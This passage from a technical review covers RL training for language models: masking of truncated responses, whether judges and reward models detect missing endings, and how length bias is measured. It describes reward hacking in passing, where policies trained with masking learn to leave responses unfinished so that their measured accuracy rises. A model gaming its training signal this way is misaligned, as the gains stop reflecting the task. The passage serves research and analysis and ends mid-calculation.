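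He and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a limit of 8K tokens. In their main training run with this limit, about 40% of responses were unfinished at first. They compared no mask with the two masks above, and explain the results by splitting the overall accuracy on a prompt into two factors:

overall accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish.

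If 60% of responses finish and 70% of those are correct, overall accuracy is 42%. If the policy learns to finish 90% of its responses but only 60% of those are correct, overall accuracy still rises to 54%. Similarly, in training without a mask, the share of unfinished responses fell sharply over the first 100 steps, and overall accuracy rose while the accuracy of finished responses dropped.

Masking before the advantage calculation had the opposite effect. Finished responses became more accurate, but more responses reached the length limit and overall accuracy fell. In the view of He and colleagues, this is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy improves the measure it trains on without getting better at the task. Masking after the calculation gave results in between, probably in part because unfinished responses still lowered the group mean.

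When the researchers tested the models with a 32K limit, which rarely cut a response short, all three methods had about the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. So masking hadn't preserved any extra reasoning ability that would show up under a higher limit. Training without a mask also shortened responses. In the main run, the average length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy, then rose again when the team increased the limit. The final training recipe used no mask.

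Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, give a mathematical explanation for a related problem. They study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a training algorithm with a second model, the critic, that predicts the average reward for each prompt. The advantage is the reward minus this prediction. If a team masks unfinished responses for both the policy and the critic, the critic learns to predict the average reward of finished responses only. Let s be the prompt, R the reward, τ a response, π the policy and C the event that the response finishes. If the critic's prediction V(s) equals E[R | s, C], then

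E[(R − V(s)) ∇log π(τ | s) | s, C] = ∇E[R | s, C].

The left side is the average update to the policy, and the right side is the direction that increases the average reward of finished responses. Unlike the accuracy formula above, the right side doesn't include the share of responses that finish as a separate factor. A policy that finishes 10% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.9 for those, therefore does better on this objective than one that finishes 90% with an average of 0.6. If unfinished responses counted as 0, the overall averages would be 0.09 and 0.54. The proof assumes a perfect critic and treats each response as a single action, so it describes actual training only approximately.

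An experiment on coding problems matched the formula's prediction. When unfinished responses were masked for both the policy and the critic, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, the reward of finished responses rose while almost every response eventually hit the limit. Training without any mask was also unstable, with repeated collapses in reward. Masking for the policy alone, so that the critic still learned from unfinished responses, worked best of the three, although the share of unfinished responses still jumped near step 160.

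### When masking helps

The generation limit may explain some of the disagreement about masking. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* compared masking unfinished responses with giving them a negative reward at four limits. At 8K tokens, where about 30% of responses were unfinished at the start of training, masking clearly helped. The benefit was smaller at 16K and almost gone at 24K. At 32K, the model trained without masking scored 71.4% on the 2024 AIME, and the model trained with it scored 70.2%. The paper reports a standard deviation of 0.7 points for scores measured this way, so the 1.2-point difference could be chance, but the model trained without masking also scored higher on three other tests.

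A likely reason is that different limits cut off different kinds of responses. A low limit cuts off many sound solutions that only need more tokens. At a high limit, more of the unfinished responses have probably already gone wrong. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, concludes that with a limit of about 20,000 tokens, masking mainly removes unproductive responses. *rStar2-Agent* (2025), a report on training a reasoning agent, found that masking had no benefit and that unfinished responses increased. Many of these repeated text, and the policy had no incentive to stop, so the team gave unfinished responses a negative reward instead of masking them.

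This explanation doesn't account for why He et al. found no lasting benefit from masking at an 8K limit, while *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* found one at the same limit. The two teams started from different models, but neither comparison shows whether that caused the difference.

A penalty can also teach a policy to write less, which helps only if the extra length was unnecessary. In *PAEC* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, about a tenth of responses initially hit the 3,072-token limit, but the share fell as the policy adapted. The paper acknowledges that the limit discourages long responses and that models that rely on long reasoning might do better with a higher one. *VL Norm* (2025) tested masking and *DAPO*'s gradual penalty on number puzzles with a 3-billion-parameter model. Masking produced the longest responses and the gradual penalty the shortest, and neither was effective.

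Another option is to mask only the unfinished responses that seem worth protecting. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a paper on coding models, masks a response at the limit only if it meets further conditions, such as containing no repeated sequences. This made training more stable than masking every unfinished response or none, and final performance was higher. However, this approach requires a reliable way to recognise promising partial work, and simple checks for repetition can make mistakes. In *rStar2-Agent*, one such check reduced reasoning scores.

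*DAPO*'s own results are hard to interpret. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 30 to 36 when the developers added masking, and from 38 to 41 when they later added the gradual penalty. But they added the techniques one after another, so each gain may depend on those already in place. The blogger kalomaze also quotes the documentation for verl, the library the developers used to build *DAPO*. It states that most of the experiments, including the best one, ran without masking because masking overlapped with the penalty. But kalomaze disputes this explanation, since only the penalty gives the policy a reason to write less.

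### Whether judges notice unfinished responses

These experiments mostly used automatic checks of the final result. A reward model or LLM judge, by contrast, may give an unfinished response an ordinary score, so a team needs to know whether its grader detects the missing ending.

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) examined unfinished responses as part of a larger test of a model that coaches dental hygiene students. They set a generation limit of 1,536 tokens, three times the median length of the training responses. Across two sets of 200 responses, 35 hit the limit and 365 finished. Five LLM judges scored each response on several qualities, usually from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The table gives the average scores for unfinished responses, then for finished ones.

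| Judge | Following instructions | Relevance | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.636 / 0.816 | 0.607 / 0.990 | 0.800 / 0.854 |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 0.693 / 0.864 | 0.979 / 0.992 | 0.914 / 0.947 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.629 / 0.992 | 0.629 / 0.998 | 0.892 / 0.939 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.271 / 0.955 | 0.436 / 0.981 | 0.829 / 0.846 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.714 / 0.991 | 0.479 / 0.988 | 0.807 / 0.781 |

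All five judges scored unfinished responses lower on following instructions, by 0.17 to 0.68. Relevance scores fell sharply for four judges and barely changed for Granite-4.2-30B. Completeness scores changed little, although completeness seems to be the quality most closely related to a missing ending. GPT-6.1 Sol scored unfinished responses slightly higher on completeness, which DeShong and colleagues call a failure of the judge on that measure.

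That conclusion may be too harsh. Nearly all of the unfinished responses contained the coaching feedback, followed by repeated, unrelated or invented text that continued until the limit. The judges assessed completeness by checking for important clinical points from a reference answer, and a response can include them all before the runaway text begins. These responses could therefore deserve both a high completeness score and a low relevance score. The study mainly tests whether judges notice runaway text, and provides little evidence about answers that stop before making an important point.

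The difference for GPT-6.1 Sol is also small. An increase of 0.026 across 35 responses is equivalent to raising about four of their scores by one step. The study reports no confidence intervals for this comparison and has no expert grades to show how large the drops should have been. All the unfinished responses came from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, so the results may partly reflect how that model fails.

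### Evidence from trained reward models

Judges receive instructions that name the qualities to assess, but a trained reward model gives only one overall score, so a missing ending can show up only in that score. The five Reddit summaries offer some evidence of how it does, although Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues didn't design them as a test.

The base model's unfinished summary got the lowest score, but it also gave poor advice instead of summarising the post. The other summary without an EOS token could easily be read as complete, so its higher score doesn't show how the reward model would score a response that stops mid-argument.

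A clearer comparison would use a finished response and a shortened copy of it, both ending with the EOS token, so that any difference in score comes from the missing text. Removing only the EOS token from the finished response would then measure the token's effect separately. Experiments that delete half of a solution use the first comparison to measure how much the missing text affects the score.

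## How much each part of a long response affects the score

If a length limit cuts off the second half of a response before scoring, the scores will usually change, but best-of-N selection may still pick the same response because it depends only on their order. Experiments that remove parts of responses suggest that the beginning is often enough to predict which chat response people prefer. But for maths solutions, removing the ending can remove much of the benefit of using a reward model.

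### Training on the beginnings of responses

Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut the responses in preference datasets to a fixed percentage of their length and trained reward models on what was left. They started each reward model from the same 2-billion-parameter Google model and used the standard Bradley-Terry loss. They tested the models on the full responses in RewardBench. The table gives the accuracy for each dataset.

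| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

A model trained on the first 40% of each response in the Skywork data scored half a point higher than one trained on the full responses. That difference is smaller than the 1–3% error that RewardBench's developers consider unavoidable, so it doesn't show that cutting helped, but it does suggest that the last 60% added little to training. The same pattern appeared in SHP, a dataset of human-written responses that the researchers included to check whether the pattern came from the way language models write.

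Accuracy changed more in individual categories than on average. With the Skywork data cut to 40%, accuracy on RewardBench's chat questions fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on its reasoning questions rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. If chat preferences showed early and reasoning errors showed late, one would expect the opposite. The paper gives one result for each setting, so some of the change may be chance variation between training runs.

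A percentage cut also differs from a scoring limit, which leaves short responses whole and removes a larger share of a response the longer it is. If the chosen response has 600 tokens and the rejected one has 400, keeping half of each leaves 300 and 200. The chosen response is still longer, so the model can learn to use length as a clue. A 200-token limit would remove that clue by making both responses the same length.

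Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on only the first halves of responses, but it scored complete responses in RewardBench. The results therefore don't show how a reward model scores a response without its ending.

### Scoring only the beginning

Another experiment in *Shallow Preference Signals* did hide the endings during scoring. It used a policy trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which can score a response without a scoring head. The score, called the implicit reward, compares the probability of each token under the trained policy π with its probability under the model before DPO, π_ref:

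r(x, y) = β × Σₜ log [π(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎)],

where β is a constant and the sum runs over the tokens of the response. The score for the first half of a response is therefore just the sum for those tokens.

The researchers cut the Skywork responses at several points and checked how often the implicit reward agreed with the preference labels. Agreement was already high when the score used only the beginning, and it rose as they included more text. The two models' predictions differed most in the early tokens. When both models give a token the same probability, its logarithm in the formula is zero and it adds nothing to the score, so later tokens tend to add less. A scoring head doesn't add up a score token by token, so its score may depend more on the ending.

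In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) tested an older DeBERTa reward model with a scoring head and about 300 million parameters. They generated responses to 50 prompts in blocks of 32 tokens, up to 128 tokens, and compared the score after each block with the final score. The correlation between the two rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third.

They also measured Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the scores. If a share p of all pairs keep the same order and there are no ties, then

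τ = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The value rose from 0.42 to 0.84, which means 71% of pairs were in their final order after one block and 92% after three. The last block therefore changed the order of about 8% of pairs, even with a correlation of 0.97.

This is weak evidence about long responses. Responses were at most 128 tokens long, and by the end of the third block the reward model had received up to 96 tokens. Any response that finished earlier already had its final score. Best-of-N selection compares responses to the same prompt, but the paper doesn't specify whether the pairs were from the same prompt. If they weren't, some of the correlation may only show that certain prompts tend to get higher scores.

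Quamar and colleagues also sampled several candidates for each block and measured the variance of their scores. It fell by 46% from the first block to the second and by more than 75% by the fourth. A 75% drop in variance halves the standard deviation, so the choice of the last block could still change the score by nearly half as much as the choice of the first.

The researchers used this pattern to improve their search for high-scoring responses by sampling many candidates for early blocks and fewer for later ones, with the same total. With this method, Mistral-7B's answers to grade-school maths problems beat its ordinary answers 77% of the time, compared with 60% when most of the candidates went to later blocks. A good start seems to help a policy write a good answer, even in maths. But this doesn't mean the ending is unimportant when scoring a response, and the researchers accept that the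 final return statement may matter more in a program.

### Removing steps from maths solutions

Researchers at Salesforce tested the effect of missing text on maths scorers. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, sampled 32 solutions to each problem and made four deletions, one at a time:

- the question
- the first half of the solution's steps
- the last half of the steps
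- all the steps, leaving only the final answer.

The scorers estimate the probability that a solution is correct. If r is the score for the full input and r* is the score after a deletion, the effect of the deletion is |r − r*|. A deletion that lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.4 has an effect of 0.5, and so does one that raises it from 0.4 to 0.9.

Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and removing all the steps changed them most. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half. These scores are from a process reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, taken at the last remaining step.

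A large change in score can be correct. If a solution is sound for ten steps and goes wrong at the eleventh, a good process reward model should give it a high score halfway through and a low one at the end. The measure also doesn't show whether the ranking changed. If every solution loses 0.3 when its ending is removed, the ranking stays the same.

Xu and colleagues therefore also used the altered scores for best-of-N selection. The scorer ranked the solutions after part of its input was removed, and the researchers checked whether the full version of the top-ranked solution was correct. The table gives average accuracy over four maths benchmarks. Without selection, accuracy was 64.4% for the policy used with the Skywork scorers and 24.8% for the smaller policy used with the Llama scorers.

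| Scorer | N | Full input | No question | No first half | No last half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 8 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork process model, 1.5B | 16 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 4 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Skywork process model, 7B | 8 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
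| Skywork process model, 7B | 16 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 4 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 29.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama outcome model, 8B | 8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 4 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama process model, 8B | 8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

(For the 7B Skywork model at N = 16 without the last half, the paper prints an average of 64.5, but the four benchmark scores beside it average 65.5.)

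Removing either half of the input lowered accuracy in every row. Removing the last half lowered it more than removing the first half in five rows, less in four and equally in one. The last half mattered most for the Skywork scorers when they had 8 or 16 solutions to choose from. With 16 solutions, the 1.5B model improved accuracy by 2.1 points using the full input, by 1.1 without the first half and by 0.2 without the last half.

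The Llama scorers kept more of their benefit. With eight solutions and the last half of each removed, the outcome model still improved accuracy by 7.8 points, three quarters of its improvement with the full input. The process model kept about 60% of its improvement. One possible reason is that the policy in these tests had only 1 billion parameters, and a weak policy may often make mistakes in the first half of a solution.

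Small differences in the table may be noise. On MATH500, one of the four benchmarks, the 1.5B scorer without the last half of the input reached 84.0% at N=4, 87.0% at N=8 and 83.6% at N=16. The N=8 result is higher than the 84.6% it reached with the full input.

Software that cuts the start of an overlong input can remove the question. In tests by Xu and colleagues, removing the question lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points for the Skywork scorers, but by 3.0 points for the Llama outcome model at N = 8. Pairing solutions with the wrong questions lowered accuracy far more. The Llama outcome model's accuracy at N = 8 fell to 24.0%, slightly worse than with no selection at all. Xu and colleagues conclude that these scorers mainly check whether the input is consistent. A maths scorer may therefore still rank solutions fairly well without the question, as long as they all address the right problem.

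### Why chat and maths can differ

The beginning of a chat response often shows whether the policy understood the request, refused it or adopted the wrong tone. If one response to a request for a packing list starts with the list and the other starts with a history of luggage, a reader can probably pick the better one after two sentences. The rest of each response is often about as good as its beginning.

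A proof or program can be correct until its last line. For example, two functions might sort a list of customers with the same code, but one returns the sorted list and the other returns the original. If the last line were cut off, a reward model would give both functions the same score.

Task type probably explains part of the difference between the studies, but the RewardBench results for chat and reasoning don't fit this explanation well. The studies also measured different things. Qi and colleagues mostly tested whether a reward model needs to see the endings of responses during training, while Xu and colleagues tested whether it needs them when scoring. A model could learn what a correct solution looks like from the first halves of many examples and still need all of a new solution to find a mistake in it.

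### Rare errors near the end

A benchmark average can hide a complete failure on a small group of responses. Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate on full responses, and that in 3% of pairs the only important difference comes after the cut. With the endings removed, the model can only guess on those pairs, so its accuracy on them is 50%. If it remains 80% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy is

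0.97 × 80% + 0.03 × 50% = 79.1%.

A drop of 0.9 points is easy to mistake for noise, even though the model can no longer judge the affected pairs at all. The average is also the same whether those pairs involve a clumsy closing sentence or a dangerous instruction.

The share of affected pairs may grow during reinforcement learning, because the policy has little incentive to avoid mistakes after the cut. If the share rose from 3% to 20%, the same calculation would give 74% accuracy. A benchmark of responses collected before training would still give 79.1%.

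Testers can look for this problem by planting errors at known positions, so that each missed error counts directly against the model instead of being hidden in an average of easier comparisons. Huang, He and colleagues planted factual and safety errors in responses of different lengths. The position of the error significantly affected accuracy. Response length also affected the accuracy of generative judges, while models with scoring heads were less sensitive to it.

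### Long inputs that fit within the limit

Reward models can also make mistakes when they receive the whole text. *LongRM* tested four generative judges, which compared pairs of responses in two tasks, answering questions about a single document and reasoning over long synthetic text. Most did well when the context was under 1,000 tokens, and one reached nearly 100% on the document questions, but accuracy fell below 50% beyond 4,000 tokens.

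Most of the length in these tests came from the source material, not the responses. To create worse responses for the benchmark, the researchers often removed or shortened the source text before a model wrote its answer. A judge then had to detect that the answer didn't fit the full source.

Some of the failures also had little to do with judging which response was better. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning task at 128,000 tokens, which is too low to be the result of guessing between two responses. The researchers read the judges' answers and found that many didn't follow the required format or gave an explanation that contradicted the final choice.

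Results on a wider range of tasks were more mixed. The table gives accuracy on pairs of responses at three context lengths, with accuracy on RewardBench's much shorter texts for comparison.

| Judge | 4K tokens | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 56.5% | 80.9% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 64.2% | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 32.8% | 36.5% | 85.4% |
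| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 65.4% | 16.8% | 0.8% | 84.4% |

The four judges had similar accuracy on short texts, but at 128K tokens two did very well and two did badly, so accuracy on short texts is a poor guide to accuracy on long ones. The mix of tasks changes with length, so the rise in accuracy for Gemini and Qwen doesn't mean that longer inputs are easier. Across the whole benchmark, questions about a single document make up about 45% of the items at 128K tokens but 4% at 4K.

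Models with scoring heads did better overall. *LongRM* tested two, each with 8 billion parameters, and they averaged 47.6% and 50.1% on the whole benchmark, compared with 42.7% for the best judge without the paper's special training. Guessing would give 37.5%, because some items ask for a ranking of three or four responses. These models can't fail by writing an answer in the wrong format, which may explain part of their advantage.

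Long-form RewardBench, by Huang, He and colleagues, tests long responses more directly. The best of more than 20 models, a Skywork reward model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 74.9%. On the maths problems, most models with scoring heads were right about 70% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 90.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this difference to Gemini's ability to reason through a solution before choosing. LLM judges supplied the preference labels for four of the benchmark's five parts, so the scores on those parts partly measure agreement with other models.

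Extending a reward model's context window lets it score longer text but may introduce new errors. *LongRM* extended Con-J-Qwen2-7B from 32K to 128K tokens in two ways, by rescaling how the model represents token positions and by training it on long texts. Both methods somewhat improved accuracy on long inputs but lowered it on RewardBench, and at 128K tokens the model showed a strong bias related to length.

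The paper's own training method worked better, raising the same judge's accuracy at 128K tokens from 0.8% to 73.9% and leaving its RewardBench accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.3%. For another judge, Qwen3-8B, the method improved accuracy on long inputs but lowered RewardBench accuracy from 81.5% to 78.1%. A larger limit prevents truncation, but a team still needs to check that the model scores both long and short texts accurately.

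## What length bias means and how it is measured

A reward model that receives every token of a finished response can still score it wrongly because of its length. People call this length bias, but they use the term for three different claims.

- **Correlation:** longer responses tend to get higher scores.
- **Causal effect:** making a response longer without making it better raises its score.
- **Length growth:** a policy trained on the scores writes longer responses than it did before.

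Below, "length bias" on its own means the causal effect.

### Why one claim doesn't prove the next

A reward model's scores can correlate with length even when length has no causal effect on them. Suppose a reward model scores recipes only by how many of the necessary steps they include. Complete recipes tend to be longer, so scores rise with length. But adding a paragraph about the history of the dish wouldn't change the score.

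Length also correlates with features unrelated to completeness. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. A reward model that favoured agreement would therefore tend to score these shorter responses higher, even if length had no direct effect on its scores.

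A causal effect of length on reward doesn't guarantee that responses will get longer during training. The policy has to be able to write longer responses, those responses have to score higher overall, and the gain has to outweigh the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a reward model adds 0.2 for every extra 100 tokens, but the policy's mistakes in those tokens lower the score by 0.5 on average, training will favour shorter responses. A low generation limit can also prevent growth.

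Growth in response length during training doesn't prove that the reward model is biased. A policy that used to leave steps out of its recipes will write longer recipes once it learns to include those steps.

### The experiments of 2023

The best-known experiments on length are from *A Long Way to Go*, in which Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models and policies from 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preference data. WebGPT contains human judgements of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical answers, with upvotes as the preference labels. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was told to write both a better and a worse reply.

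The researchers trained the policies with PPO and compared each one with its starting model. The win rates come from AlpacaFarm, which uses OpenAI models to simulate human annotators.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
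| Win rate after ordinary training | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate of the longest of eight responses | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The researchers calculated the third row by grouping responses into 20-token length ranges and comparing scores before and after training within each range. If a policy replaces 100-token responses that score 1 with 200-token responses that score 2, its average reward rises by 1 but the gain within each range is zero. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82, of which only 0.02 came from higher scores at similar lengths.

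This method probably overstates the role of length, because it counts any real improvement that takes more words as an effect of length. The WebGPT figure is also weak because few responses had similar lengths before and after training. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more and the share rose to 15%. The Stack responses were already close to the length limit before training, so the policy had less room to raise its reward by writing more.

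Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that uses nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, a 100-token response gets 0.64, a 156-token response gets 1 and a 230-token response gets 0.53. The formula therefore favours a moderate increase in length and penalizes going too far.

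Policies trained on this formula won about as often as policies trained on the learned reward models, so win rate alone can't be used to distinguish a learned reward model from a word count. The reward models may still have measured more than length, since the two kinds of training could have improved the responses in different ways.

Any preference for long responses among the simulated annotators could explain only part of the win rates, because on WebGPT, training on length produced shorter responses than picking the longest of eight (an average of 118 tokens against 141) but a higher win rate (56% against 48%). The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the policy from repeating itself, so it lengthened its responses by being more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the WebGPT responses grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

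The preference data favoured longer responses only slightly, as measured by how often the longer response was the preferred one, but the reward models' scores depended much more strongly on length. The last row below gives the average correlation between score and length among eight responses to the same prompt.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of always picking the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
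| Accuracy of the reward model | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

WebGPT had the weakest preference for longer responses in its data, but its reward model had the strongest correlation between length and score. During training, the gap between the chosen and rejected scores stayed near zero for most pairs, which suggests that the model learned little from them. Where the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, even when annotators had rejected it. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have taught the model to rely on length.

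A weaker correlation didn't always lead to less growth in length. On RLCD, a change to the training data lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, but the policy trained on the new reward model wrote 112 tokens on average instead of 94.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues found a similar correlation in *Loose lips sink ships* (2023). They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which contains human preferences between chatbot replies, and used it to score 4,000 responses from a policy that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Longer responses tended to score higher. The researchers explain this with a causal diagram in which length is a confounder, meaning it is related both to a response's content and to the annotators' choices. The reward model can then learn to favour length instead of what the annotators wanted. This explanation is plausible, but a plot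 of scores against lengths can't confirm it.

These experiments are strong evidence of correlation and length growth in the models of the time. They are weaker evidence of a causal effect, because none of them changed a response's length while keeping its content the same. The growth isn't universal. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found that training with an ordinary WebGPT reward model made responses about 32% longer, but their preliminary experiments with other models and datasets didn't always show this growth.

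### Pooled and within-prompt correlation

A pooled correlation combines responses to many prompts in one calculation. A within-prompt correlation uses only responses to the same prompt, and researchers usually average it over many prompts. The two can have opposite signs, as in this example with one easy prompt and one hard one.

| Prompt | Lengths in tokens | Scores | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
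| Easy | 100, 200, 300 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 |
| Hard | 800, 900, 1,000 | 6, 5, 4 | −1 |
| Both together | All six | All six | +0.75 |

The pooled figure is positive because the hard prompt has both longer responses and higher scores. With an average length of 550 and an average score of 3.5, the calculation is

2,750 / √(775,000 × 17.5) ≈ 0.75,

where 2,750 is the sum of the products of each response's distance from the two averages, and the numbers under the root are the sums of the squared distances. Yet for either prompt, every extra 100 tokens comes with a score one point lower.

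Best-of-N selection compares only responses to the same prompt, so the within-prompt correlation is the one that matters for it. In this example, it would pick the shortest response to each prompt, which is 100 tokens long for the easy prompt and 800 for the hard one. Someone who looked only at the pooled correlation would expect it to pick long responses.

The pooled figure also depends on something that preference training leaves undetermined. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. If b(x) is the constant for prompt x, then

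σ((r(chosen) + b(x)) − (r(rejected) + b(x))) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If a second reward model scored each response to the hard prompt 5 points lower, those scores would be 1, 0 and −1. The loss and the best-of-N choices would stay the same, but the pooled correlation would change from +0.75 to −0.90.

Reinforcement learning is also largely unaffected by such constants. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt, which removes the constant. More generally, the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the starting model π_ref gives each response a probability proportional to

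π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding b(x) multiplies this expression by the same factor for every response to the prompt, so the probabilities stay the same.

The pooled correlation does matter when a team compares scores across prompts. If the team filters a dataset to responses that score above 3.5, it will keep all three responses to the hard prompt and none to the easy one. The filtered dataset will contain only long responses, even though the reward model gave shorter responses higher scores within each prompt.

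Pooled and within-prompt comparisons also differ in real data. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, examined reward-model scores for five responses to each of 5,000 prompts. The pooled correlation between score and length was 0.31, but the longest response scored highest for only 30.8% of prompts. The paper concludes that length was not the main factor in the scores. Still, random choice would pick the longest of five responses 20% of the time, so longer responses had an advantage, which may or may not reflect better quality.

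Lamparth and colleagues found a larger discrepancy when they applied a published length correction to five reward models, using 64 responses to each prompt. Ignoring signs, the average pooled correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037, while the average within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. After the correction, the within-prompt correlation was negative for four of the five models. Recent reward models can also look biased or unbiased depending on the measure. Fein and colleagues reported an overall correlation of 0.37 for an Ai2 model on RewardBench 2, while Lamparth and colleagues reported a within-prompt average of −0.06 for an Ai2 model of the same size on other prompts.

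Even a within-prompt correlation can miss a preference for the longest response. If five responses have lengths of 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 tokens and scores of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 5, the correlation is zero, but best-of-N selection picks the longest. It therefore helps to report how often the longest response wins, as *PIKA* does, and to compare that rate with 1/N.

A single correlation also hides any change in the relationship between length and score as responses get longer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues trained a small model to predict a reward model's scores from length alone in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025). The predicted score rose steeply among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and in some cases fell slightly among the longest. A correlation measured on short chat replies may therefore be a poor guide to how the same reward model scores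 a twenty-page report.

### Should scores ignore length?

Researchers disagree about what the correlation should be. In one view, a good reward model's scores have no correlation with length. Shen and colleagues argue that length alone shouldn't decide whether a response is helpful or harmless. Taken literally, that would allow some correlation, but they designed their method to spread scores more evenly across lengths. Zhao and colleagues go further and train their reward model so that its scores correlate as little as possible with the curve they fitted. They argue that human raters favour longer responses too often, and that reward models exploit this tendency.

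Bu and colleagues argue instead that length is a "context-specific factor" in human judgement. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually wants detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. They conclude that the right correlation between length and reward depends on the prompt, and that removing it everywhere makes the reward model worse. Singhal and colleagues also accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer responses can be more informative.

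The two sides use similar evidence but interpret it differently. Zhao and colleagues split preference pairs into those where the chosen response is longer and those where the rejected response is longer. The first group makes up 58% of their data, so a model that always picked the longer response would score 100% on that group, 0% on the second and 58% overall. They therefore take a drop in accuracy on the first group as a sign that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut.

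Bu and colleagues also classify their WebGPT pairs by comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses, but call the two groups "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral". An ordinary reward model was wrong on 19% of the length-sensitive pairs and 64% of the length-neutral ones. When they balanced the training data to remove the correlation, the error rates became 44% and 37%, and overall accuracy fell from 62.2% to 59.1%. Bu and colleagues consider the extra errors on the length-sensitive pairs a real loss, because people wanted the longer response.

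Accuracy on the preference labels can't show which interpretation is correct, because the labels are the same in both cases. If annotators sometimes choose a response merely because it looks thorough, the length-sensitive group will include those mistakes, and a model that repeats them will be counted as accurate. But if the longer response really was more useful, a model that ignores the extra detail is wrong.

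Length bias is hard to measure partly because a longer response may contain more information, more unnecessary words, or both. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides response quality into desirability, which includes relevance and logic, and information mass, which is the amount of information in the response. The paper measures information mass by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the prompt.

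For example, a token with a probability of 1/4 given everything before it carries 2 bits of information, so ten such tokens carry 20 bits. If the response then repeats those ten tokens and each has a probability of 0.99, the repetition adds only about 0.15 bits. The response is twice as long but contains less than 1% more information. The amount of information can't measure quality by itself, though, because random words are hard to predict and so carry a lot of it.

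In the paper's experiment, responses prompted to be detailed won most often, followed by those with no such instruction and then by concise ones. This order is consistent with LLM judges favouring informative responses. But the detailed responses were presumably also longer, so a judge that favoured length alone would produce the same order.

The target is hard to define even with human judges. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for assessing quality, people chose between better and worse outputs, and the better one was longer in 99.3% of cases. A follow-up used new outputs with the lengths reversed, and the share of choices favouring the better output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

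One can split these results into a quality advantage Q and a length advantage L, both measured in percentage points above an even 50%. If length helps the better output as much in the original pairs as it hurts in the reversed ones, then

Q + L = 20.3 and Q − L = −6.3,

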